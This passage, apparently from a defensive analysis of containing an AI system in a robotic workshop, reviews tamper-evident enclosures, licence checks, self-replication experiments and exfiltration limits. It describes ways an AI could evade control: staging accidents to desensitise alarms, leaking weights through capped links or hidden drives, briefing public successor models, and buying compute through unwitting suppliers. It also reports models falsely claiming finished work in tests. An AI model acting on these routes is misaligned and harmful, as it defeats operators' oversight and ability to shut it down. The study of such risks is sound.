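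The formula also assumes that the system starts at a random time. If it starts just after the inspector has left, the next visit is a full day away and the expected delay rises to $\tau/p$, or 26.7 hours. If visits instead come at random times, still averaging one a day, the expected delay is 26.7 hours whenever the system starts. The worst-case average is therefore unchanged, but the system is no longer guaranteed 24 undisturbed hours.

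The weakest assumption is that inspections are independent. An inspector who misses a repair once will probably miss it again. If one repair in ten is good enough that no inspector ever notices it, the expected delay before detection is infinite, however frequent the inspections are.

### Enclosures that destroy their own keys

Johnston traced the failures of seals to a common weakness. Seals often detect an intrusion, but they must then keep the evidence until someone inspects them, and in the meantime an intruder can hide it, erase it or replace the whole seal. Johnston proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which starts with a secret showing that nobody has yet opened the container and erases that secret as soon as it detects an intrusion. The intruder then has no evidence to hide and would have to guess the missing secret. The chance of a correct guess is 1 in 65,536 for a two-byte secret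 and about 1 in 4.3 billion for a four-byte one. Johnston's group built one such seal from parts costing less than $8. Inspectors also have to report the secret to headquarters, so they can't claim to have checked a seal without reading it.

A secure enclosure can protect a cryptographic key with a sensing mesh, a fine conductor that runs back and forth through the walls. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance and erases the key if cutting or drilling changes the reading. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of such active sensing at around a millisecond. They would add sensors for radiation, lasers, temperature and voltage glitches, and let several of them trigger the response independently, so that an intruder can't disable the protection at a single point. The sensors need a battery, because otherwise someone could cut the power before opening the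 enclosure.

Other enclosures compute the key from the mesh instead of storing it. Manufacturing leaves small random differences between meshes in their electrical properties, and a circuit can measure these to produce the key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Opening the housing changes the mesh, so the same measurement no longer yields the key. This works even if the battery is dead, since the key depends on the mesh's structure.

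PUFs have two main drawbacks. Computing the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop an intruder once the machine is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore describes an enclosure that derives its key at start-up and then uses the same circuitry for active monitoring. The key also has to pass through ordinary wires and memory while the chip uses it, where someone with very fine instruments might read it. Petrie and Aarne propose placing those wires where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF.

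### From a daily inspection to a continuous one

If the enclosure contains a secret key, the operators can check the cabinet without visiting it. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that people investigate any that fails to send one on schedule.

In the workshop, the operators could send the cabinet a new random number every minute, which rules out replays just as it does with chip licences. A small processor inside would sign the number with the enclosure's key and return it, and the operators would verify the signature. If the enclosure has erased its key, nobody can produce a valid reply, however skilled the robot arms are.

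The absence of a valid reply should count as evidence of tampering. If the operators treated it as a network fault until proven otherwise, the system could cut the cable and gain as many hours as it would have between daily inspections. A reasonable rule is to refuse further licences automatically and send a person to look. Even if the replies resume, the refusal should stand until that person has examined the cabinet and found an explanation.

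The simplest way to enforce this rule is to combine the status message with the licence request. The enclosure would sign the random numbers that the chips send out when they need new licences, and the operators' server would refuse any request without a valid signature. Noticing and deciding would then take almost no time, and the chips would stop within an hour of the break-in. The system could work directly on the exposed chips during that hour, but at one edit a minute, it would complete only about 60 of the 65,000 or more edits needed to disable Petrie's security blocks.

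A valid reply proves only that the enclosure still has its key. The AI system inside an intact enclosure may still be misbehaving in another way, such as by sending its weights out through a legitimate network connection.

### The flexHEG enclosure

The most complete plans for such an enclosure come from a project on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are meant to let AI developers prove to outsiders, such as regulators or other countries, what they are doing with their chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the basic design, in which an accelerator, its memory and an auxiliary "guarantee processor" share one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor checks what the accelerator is doing, and encrypts and signs data. If the sensors detect tampering, they wipe the secrets on both chips. Optionally, they can also blow large numbers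 of microscopic fuses to disable the accelerator permanently.

The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. This protects owners from sabotage, but the operators of the workshop couldn't use it as an off-switch and would still need licences or a stop signal.

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that problems remain, one of which is heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the thirteen older H100s in the workshop's cabinet, at up to 700 watts each, would together produce about 9 kilowatts. Air cooling needs holes in the wall. They suggest filling these with metallised foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio waves to sense whether the foam's shape has changed. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no coolant crosses the boundary.

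Fast connections are another difficulty. If each chip has its own enclosure, traffic between them crosses unprotected space and must be encrypted. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of it would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting its slower link to the wider network, at 128 gigabytes a second, would take about 0.5 per cent. Ansari regards the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor as an open engineering question. The workshop can largely avoid this problem because all thirteen chips fit in one enclosure and only the outside connections need protection.

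A large enclosure is harder to maintain, however. Ideally nobody would ever open it, but chips fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. At the same rate per chip, the workshop would have an interruption about every

$$\frac{16{,}000 \times 54}{466 \times 13} \approx 143 \text{ days}$$

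or about thirteen in five years. Many would need only a restart, and spare chips could replace the ones that fail. Still, someone will probably have to open the cabinet at some point. A repair destroys the evidence as thoroughly as an attack does, so the operators would have to supervise it, inspect the contents and then install a new key.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to datacentre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years and produce something usable within one to three years. That is a small project by AI industry standards. The estimate covers only a best-effort, tamper-evident enclosure. They estimate that the whole flexHEG programme, including its guarantee processor and automated checks, would cost $10 million to $100 million. An enclosure that could withstand an open attack by a government would be a separate and harder project. They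 judge that the best existing enclosures are very difficult to get through, but that a state could probably do it.

### What certification covers

Buyers of secure hardware often rely on FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices that store and use keys. The table combines summaries of the physical requirements for the standard's four levels from atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019) and AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), and adds what each level would mean if a robot arm cut through the side wall of the workshop's cabinet.

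| Level | Main physical requirements | If an arm cuts through the side wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | No evidence required |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering | Visible damage, until someone repairs it |
| 3 | Strong enclosure, with detection and response at covers and doors | The keys may survive, because the sensors need not cover the wall |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure, with protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults | The enclosure erases its unprotected keys |

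Only level 4, the top FIPS 140 rating, fits a system that has machine tools and can choose where to cut. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with that rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers did break an older IBM device. All four protect cryptographic hardware, which produces far less heat than a cabinet of accelerators.

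A certificate means that an accredited laboratory has tested a module against the requirements. The standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". It is designed to counter hackers, political activists and economic competitors who want sensitive data, and its main aim is to make an attack not worth the effort. An AI system trying to escape would have a quite different goal and might put almost any amount of effort into it. The version of the standard also matters, because under the timetable of the CMVP, the US and Canadian certification programme, certificates for the previous version, FIPS 140-2, cover only existing government systems after 21 September 2026.

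### Is evidence enough?

Ansari's April 2026 review covers 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", although inspection takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Verification with flexHEG enclosures still needs research and development.

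Ansari argues that designers should stop aiming for tamper-proof hardware and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a better model. A country may be able to interfere with its own equipment, but doing so should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers: companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states. For the first two, circumvention should cost more than compliance. States can afford the necessary laboratories, so the aim is to detect their tampering. Ansari adds that even a state could hardly edit thousands of chips one at a time.

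That last argument doesn't help the workshop much, because the AI system has only thirteen chips to tamper with. A more serious problem is that the threat of detection may not deter it. Inspection works best against what security researchers call a covert adversary, one who will spend heavily on cheating but badly wants not to be caught. Petrie and Aarne's example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped to rig cars to pass emissions tests. The company could still be held to account when the fraud came out. An AI system would be a covert adversary only until it had a copy running elsewhere. After that it would have less reason to hide, since it might lose very little when an inspector found the broken seal.

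Petrie and Aarne make a similar distinction. Tamper evidence is enough to verify how people have used their chips, but guarantees about future use need an enclosure that disables the accelerator before anyone can get around the controls. An off-switch is a guarantee about the future, so Ansari's standard suits the companies and states it was written for better than the workshop. Whether the prospect of being caught would deter the system is a separate question.

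### False alarms, and arms beside the cabinet

A sensitive alarm will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. With one status message a minute, the workshop's operators expect 525,600 replies a year. If ordinary network faults lose one reply in 10,000, an alarm on every missed reply will give about 53 false alarms a year, or one a week. Waiting for three missed replies in a row would delay the alarm by only two minutes and remove nearly all the false ones if the faults were independent. Real faults tend to come in bursts, so some false alarms would remain. The operators could slow the accelerators after the first missed reply and refuse further licences after the third.

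The enclosure's own sensors can also give false alerts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even rare ones could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each enclosure gave one false alert in ten years, a datacentre with 10,000 enclosures would have nearly three a day, but the workshop, with its single cabinet, would have one a decade. The workshop can therefore use much more sensitive sensors and respond more strongly to an alert, though erasing keys is probably better than blowing fuses, because the operators can replace keys after an inspection.

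Human inspectors raise false alarms too. When Johnston's group showed volunteers genuine and counterfeit impressions of clay seals, the volunteers were wrong nearly a third of the time. They also called too many impressions fake, although the testers had told them that fakes were rare. Operators who have investigated many false alarms may check the next one less carefully.

An AI system could use apparent accidents to make the operators ignore signs of tampering. In the workshop, its arms move heavy parts all day, and an arm might knock the cabinet every few weeks. Each time, the operators would find a dent, a plausible explanation and no other damage. They might then make the sensors less sensitive, or stop treating a damaged seal as suspicious. Johnston noted that intruders can pass off a damaged seal as an accident in transit, and recommended placing the seal inside the container, where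 accidental damage is harder to claim. The workshop's operators could also adopt a rule that any contact with the cabinet, even accidental, stops the system until someone has inspected the cabinet. Frequent knocks would then reduce the system's working time.

Most tamper-evident designs assume that the intruder has limited time or access. The workshop's system has dexterous robot arms next to its own enclosure and up to 24 hours between inspections, about 2,000 times as long as the median attack in Johnston's tests. It could also make replicas of the seals and practise on them. Seals within the arms' reach are therefore probably worth very little on their own. The operators should buy the seals and the enclosure from outside the workshop, store the spares and reference samples off the site, and allow only people to maintain the cabinet.

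The operators should also move the cabinet out of the workshop. A hundred metres of optical fibre delays each command by about half a microsecond, far too little to affect a robot arm. With the cabinet in another building, the system would have to send a machine through doors and past cameras before it could touch a seal, and the operators could raise the alarm if any machine left the workshop.

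## Could the system copy itself onto computers that already exist?

Because the cabinet is in another building, the AI system can't easily tamper with it. It may not need to, because it could send its weights over a network and start up somewhere else. A running copy needs the weights, software that loads them and connects the model to its tools, hardware with enough memory, and power. It also needs continued access to the hardware, since an owner who finds the copy can delete it. A copy of the workshop's system would need another thirteen accelerators like those in the cabinet.

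### From separate skills to a complete copy

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* separately tested the skills a system needs to copy itself. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining weights, getting them to run on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access. One task is to sign up for a cloud account, and a harder one is to deploy a copy that can then deploy another. The best of the seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. It met the same standard on the hardest versions of nine families.

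The models failed completely at an identity check that required a forged ID and a matching photograph. They also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded only that a model probably can't replicate if it can't do all the component tasks, and that a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them. The scores may also understate what the models could do, because some models skipped parts of a task that looked unethical, or reported finishing work they had not started.

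Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether 32 models with public weights could carry out the whole copying process when given access to the target machine. Each model ran in an isolated software environment with seven accelerators and received a login for a second environment with one accelerator on the same server. It had to copy its files across, identify and install any missing software, and start a copy that could answer a greeting. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5-14B, which fits on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

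Pan and colleagues stopped each trial after 40 minutes for smaller models and two hours for larger ones, and compared this limit to the time before a human supervisor notices an escape. Every successful copy therefore took under two hours. However, the files never left the server, so the trials don't show how much a slow network would delay copying.

Making more copies is also easier than making a copy that the operators can't reach. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, told AI agents to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting down parts of it. Of the 21 model configurations tested, 18 started at least one extra instance of themselves in some runs. Most added instances to the group that the process was shrinking. These were not unmonitored copies in any useful sense, because the process could still shut them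 down. Only seven configurations ever moved to a separate group, and the most successful did so in 70 per cent of its runs.

### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) withheld the main help that Pan and colleagues had given. The team, at the AI risk organisation Palisade Research, gave each model one instruction, to break into a named server and set up a working copy there, and no help after that. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, and the table shows the results for the first target.

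| Model | Weights copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
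| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a public model. Their results therefore measure how well they can install a model, but not whether they could obtain their own weights.

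The Claude models rarely failed to break in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse. It transferred the weights in 32 of those runs but got the copy to answer in only six. Three months later, Opus 4.6 got a working copy in 29 of 36. The difficulty of setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine was disappearing quickly.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one. It copied itself to the American server, the American copy made one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

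One successful chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work. In a separate series on a single site, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If the steps were independent and each copy had one attempt, a full chain would succeed about once in a thousand tries:

$$0.19 \times 0.09 \times 0.06 \approx 0.001$$

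A real system could try each step many times, so its odds of success would be higher than that, as long as its failures didn't alert anyone.

### How far do the results carry over?

The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one simple flaw, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where a real company would seldom leave them. The researchers told the models to replicate and named the machine to attack. That machine had suitable accelerators, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable.

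Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more sceptical about the practical danger. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, saw the hacks as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks and was more worried about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting alone. Watkins also thought that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos couldn't yet copy itself because it would need too much hardware. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called the result "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer). The experts' main practical objection was that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious.

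Air and colleagues reply mainly that the success rate for Claude models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in under a year. They add that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that their agents used several transfer methods, so there is no single pattern to look for. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder.

Whether anyone would notice a copy being transferred depends on the network's usual traffic. In a datacentre that moves models between servers every day, another 119 gigabytes (the size of Qwen3.5-122B) might pass unnoticed. The workshop mostly sends out short reports and orders for materials, so the same transfer would stand out if anyone measured it. Watkins's point about hardware also holds for the workshop's system. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100 accelerators at $5 to $8 an hour, so thirteen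 would cost roughly $800 to $1,250 a day. A copy would have to steal that much computing power, or earn or steal the money to pay for it.

### Cheaper hardware

Later results weaken the hardware argument, at least for small models. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reported that a model on a single accelerator could keep an AI worm spreading through an isolated test network. An Anthropic study from October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), looked at devices as cheap as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model working on eight of the nine types of hardware tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the replication steps but made mistakes combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger public model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests.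 Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would catch up with it by the end of 2026.

A Chinese-language account, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), gives more figures. GLM-5.2's task was to spread a separate 8-billion-parameter model across eight machines. It reached all eight in four trials out of five, and seven in the other. When each copy passed its notes on errors to the next, the success rate for installing a model rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. These tests have the same weaknesses as Palisade's. GLM-5.2 was not copying its own weights, and the researchers had removed some security measures, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

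The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. They installed the pieces by hand, so this shows only that such hardware can run a model. At that ratio, the workshop's trillion parameters would need nearly 600 boxes. Such a setup would be very poorly suited to running machine tools, but it might be adequate for a copy that only has to persist.

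Nobody has reported a full escape outside a test. In October, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had broken out of their own environments and into other people's, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

As replication became more practical, AI developers gave it less weight in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which abilities call for extra safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. In 2024 it made replication a checkpoint that doesn't by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release. The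 workshop's operators therefore shouldn't assume that a released model is unable to copy itself, and would have to test it.

### How long would a terabyte take to leave?

The minimum transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so at 10 gigabits a second it takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{10}} = 800 \text{ seconds} \approx 13 \text{ minutes}$$

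Copying a 1-terabyte model takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or 100 days if the operators cap outgoing traffic at 10 gigabytes a day. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one would halve these times but would probably reduce the model's quality somewhat.

The operators' most important deadline is the end of the transfer. Setting up the copy takes longer, but once all the data has arrived, a script or a small model on the receiving machine could finish the setup after the original has stopped. An expired licence halts only the accelerators, so the operators also have to cut the connection between the machines.

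Suppose they take 30 minutes to decide, as OpenAI's rule allows, and can then stop the transfer immediately. At 10 gigabits a second, the transfer finishes before they can stop it, even if they notice it the moment it begins. At 1 gigabit a second, they have 103 minutes to notice it. Under the cap, they have more than 99 days.

A cap this low is practical only because the workshop has little to send. It works out at about 0.93 megabits a second, and the operators could enforce it with a link whose electronics can't go faster, so software couldn't lift the limit. The link should be outside the cabinet and out of reach of the arms. The operators also have to keep their backups of the weights somewhere the system can't reach, or the cap protects only one of several copies.

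The cap doesn't prevent copying if nobody ever checks the traffic. A system that hid its weights in ordinary traffic and used half of its allowance would finish sending them out in 200 days, and a workshop may run for years.

### Machines that can carry a disk

A network cap limits only what goes through the network. If a robot arm could plug a storage drive into the cabinet, a drive that writes 500 megabytes a second would hold the full terabyte after 33 minutes. A vehicle might then take an hour to deliver it to a computer elsewhere. Over the whole 93 minutes, the data would have moved at an average of

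$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{5{,}600 \text{ seconds}} \approx 1.4 \text{ gigabits a second}$$

which is about 1,500 times as fast as the cap allows. The vehicle could also bring the drive to a machine that has no network connection at all, and an arm could plug it in.

The sealed cabinet should therefore have no sockets for storage. With the cabinet in another building, the weights would first have to travel down the optical fibre to the workshop, where the arms could save them to a drive. So the operators need to limit how much data can pass through that fibre, as well as through the connection to the outside world.

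Robot control only just fits under such a cap. Ten arms with six joints each, receiving a four-byte command for every joint 250 times a second, use about 5 gigabytes a day. At 1,000 commands a second they would use 21 gigabytes, twice the limit, so commands would have to be less frequent and the arms' own controllers would have to work out the fine movements between them. Camera images take up far more space, but they need no cap because they travel towards the cabinet.

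An unnoticed leak through the commands would still fill a drive in the workshop within a few months. The operators can make this harder by keeping spare drives out of the workshop and checking what the machines carry when they leave. But a drive the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and a system with machine tools could hide one inside almost any product it makes, where a physical inspection would probably miss it.

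### Smaller successors

The system could also send a much smaller successor instead of a full copy. Qwen3.6-27B carried out the chain across three continents with one accelerator at each site. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 54 gigabytes, which fit in the 80 gigabytes of a single A100. Air and colleagues put the rent for an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour.

| What the system sends | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabytes a day |
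|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workshop's full weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 100 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 gigabytes | 95 seconds | 16 minutes | 12 days |
| A 27-billion-parameter model, two bytes each | 54 gigabytes | 43 seconds | 7 minutes | 5.4 days |
| An 8-billion-parameter model, one byte each | 8 gigabytes | 6 seconds | 1 minute | 19 hours |
| Instructions for a public model | 100 kilobytes | under a second | under a second | about a second |

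The last row is the most troublesome. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent noticed that the weights it had to copy were public and downloaded them to the target from Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested it. A system that did the same would only need to send its instructions and plans, so even the strictest practical cap would hardly slow it down. Encrypting the workshop's weights wouldn't help either, since the successor wouldn't use them.

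Such a successor would lack much of what the original knows and can do, and passing on that knowledge takes a lot of computing. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a model could reproduce. Copying the weight file is exact and takes little computing. In an experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, teaching a new model from the old one's output took billions of tokens and days of computing, and still passed on only part of the knowledge. Hintze concludes that teaching still takes too many resources to be a practical way for a large model to reproduce. Hintze also expects the size of current models to make covert spreading easy to detect, but allows that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

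The workshop's system would also have to do any such training on the accelerators that the operators license and watch, unless it already had other accelerators. The more plausible danger is a public model with good instructions and perhaps a little extra training. It is uncertain how faithfully such a model would pursue the original system's goals. It might misunderstand its instructions or refuse them, as Qwen3.5-122B did in 62 per cent of its first runs. But the system could start many successors and would need only one to work. It could also give the successor a modest task, such as renting more hardware and waiting for a drive to arrive.

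The cap therefore protects the workshop's own weights well but does very little to guard against successors. To guard against successors, the operators would have to control whom the system can contact, for example by allowing connections only to themselves and a short list of suppliers. Even then, a vehicle could carry a page of instructions to an outside computer as easily as it could carry a drive.

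### Could anyone remove an escaped copy?

A single copy on a known server is a small problem because the server's owner can switch it off. A copy of the workshop's full system would be fairly easy to locate, since it needs at least thirteen accelerators running together and somebody pays for their electricity. Copies become harder to find and switch off as they get smaller and spread across more owners. Zhou and Freeman point out that a population of cheap devices has no central point to shut off, although they expect it to grow slowly, doubling over days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that once replicating agents are loose, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown on all the systems that host them.

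In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined the extreme case in which an AI system has spread or will soon spread around the world and threatens human well-being and the US government on a large scale. Vermeer asked what the United States could do quickly and alone, and considered three options.

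The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and datacentres may be shielded similarly. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them. The explosions would probably also wreck electrical grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer adds that the pulse would do more harm than good if the AI survived in shielded robots or could restore itself from backups. This is a serious concern with general-purpose actuators, because a system that kept a few working machines could repair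 the others while people struggled without power.

Shutting down the internet would cause less permanent damage, but it is hard to do. The internet's routing depends on large network companies, most of them probably outside the United States. Its address directory has 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which are American, so disabling the directory may be more feasible. However, other computers keep copies of its entries for about a day, and an AI system could use numerical addresses instead. Vermeer judges that physically disconnecting everything is out of the question because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links and satellites. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. These measures would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove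 the copies from each computer and coordinate that work without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is specialised AI. One kind, "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the escaped system needs. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete copies. It could use whole datacentres, while the escaped system would have only the computing power it could steal. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative. Tight human control might leave a hunter/killer AI too limited to win, but giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape control too.

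None of the three options is a dependable remedy. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular datacentres, which would be more useful while there were only a few copies. Those measures depend on knowing where the copies are and who is responsible for them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack. The workshop's operators could at least answer that question quickly if they kept records of everything their system sent out and told cloud companies what to look for. Vermeer recommends making such arrangements with partners before a crisis, but puts the greatest weight on preventing the escape.

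## Could the system build a new computer with its own machines?

The workshop's AI system could build its own computer instead of using other people's. How hard this is depends mostly on which parts it can get ready-made. The mathematician John von Neumann, who founded the theory of self-reproducing machines, imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine follows instructions on a tape to pick up parts, throw back the wrong ones and join the right ones. When the duplicate is complete, the machine copies its tape into the duplicate and switches it on.

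The theory leaves open how complex the parts are. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a NASA study, points out that reproduction would be very easy for a robot that only has to put a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot. The study's list of development milestones starts with a machine that can duplicate itself from supplied parts and ends with one that needs only raw materials. Similarly, the workshop's system could assemble a computer from finished chips, have other firms make the parts without knowing their purpose, or manufacture the chips itself.

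### Assembling finished chips

A full copy of the system needs thirteen accelerators, plus ordinary processors, memory, disks, power supplies and cooling. All of these can be bought. At $25,000 each, the accelerators would cost $325,000. They draw up to 9 kilowatts, and the other parts might raise the total to about 12. Assembly needs only hand tools and protection against static electricity, and a technician with all the parts could probably finish in a day or two.

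The workshop's arms can by assumption repair most kinds of machine, so a week seems a reasonable guess for building a new computer. Today's robots would probably take longer. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that they can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Seating an accelerator in its socket takes more precision than folding a box, but the sockets are standardised and the system could practise. Binder argues that robots were held back by their inability to see and think, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

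The new computer would still need the weights. Under the cap of 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out of the cabinet would take 100 days, longer than assembling the computer. But a small successor could be copied out within a week under the same cap, and could run on a single accelerator in a computer that draws less than a kilowatt.

### Robots that carry their own computers

The workshop might not have to buy any chips, because many of the machines it repairs contain computers. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run a general-purpose AI model. They mainly consider what happens if a hostile state, a criminal or a rogue AI hijacks such robots, and warn that a single software update might be enough to make millions of them serve an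 adversary.

The workshop's system is authorized to control its robots, so it doesn't need to hijack them. If a robot's onboard computer can run a large model, a copy of the system could start there without any new hardware being assembled.

Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving each robot only the sensors, strength and computing power that its task requires. They also suggest prohibiting advanced AI from building or downloading robot controllers without human authorisation, and allowing software updates only over a wire at approved charging stations. They concede that limiting what robots can do makes them less useful, and that inspectors would struggle to check large numbers of robots.

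The workshop would lose little by limiting the onboard computers, because the system runs on the computer in the cabinet. The operators could choose fixed arms whose controllers are too weak to run a language model. They could also have a person remove the computer from any robot that comes in for repair, though this would make some faults harder to diagnose.

### Suppliers who don't know what they are making

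An order for thirteen accelerators would stand out in the accounts of a workshop that normally buys steel. *Environments for killing AIs* (2013) mentions that an AI system could avoid this by having its computer built from custom parts by a company that thinks it is making a medical scanner. The story is believable because real scanners need powerful computers to turn their measurements into images. The system could also divide the work among several firms, so that none of them saw the whole design.

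Ordering a custom computer requires no machine tools or robots, only money, a name to order under and a delivery address. Custom circuit boards usually take a few weeks, so a complete machine might take two to four months. The system would still need to obtain accelerators. An engineer would recognise them, but might see nothing odd about them if he or she believed the product was a scanner.

The essay's answer is a "Watcher", an automated monitor that would check, among other things, the designs used by companies whose products someone could turn into custom computers. The essay admits that people might not trust anything with that much access. It also proposes treating an AI as rogue unless it keeps itself in a state that others can fully monitor.

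The workshop's operators could apply the same rule to purchases without a Watcher. A human engineer would review every order and reject any part whose purpose the system couldn't explain. This works less well if the workshop designs products for customers. The system could then give a real scanner more computing power than the scanner needs, and the customer would pay for the hardware and provide the electricity.

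### Making the chips

Chip manufacturing is far harder. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, announced in December 2022 that it had started building its second factory in Arizona and planned to begin production there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). It later delayed the start to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). On that schedule, even an experienced manufacturer will have needed nearly five years to start production at a new factory.

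Part of that time is for installing and adjusting the equipment. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first machines would arrive in the last quarter of 2026. Once they are installed, getting the production lines ready can take up to another year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

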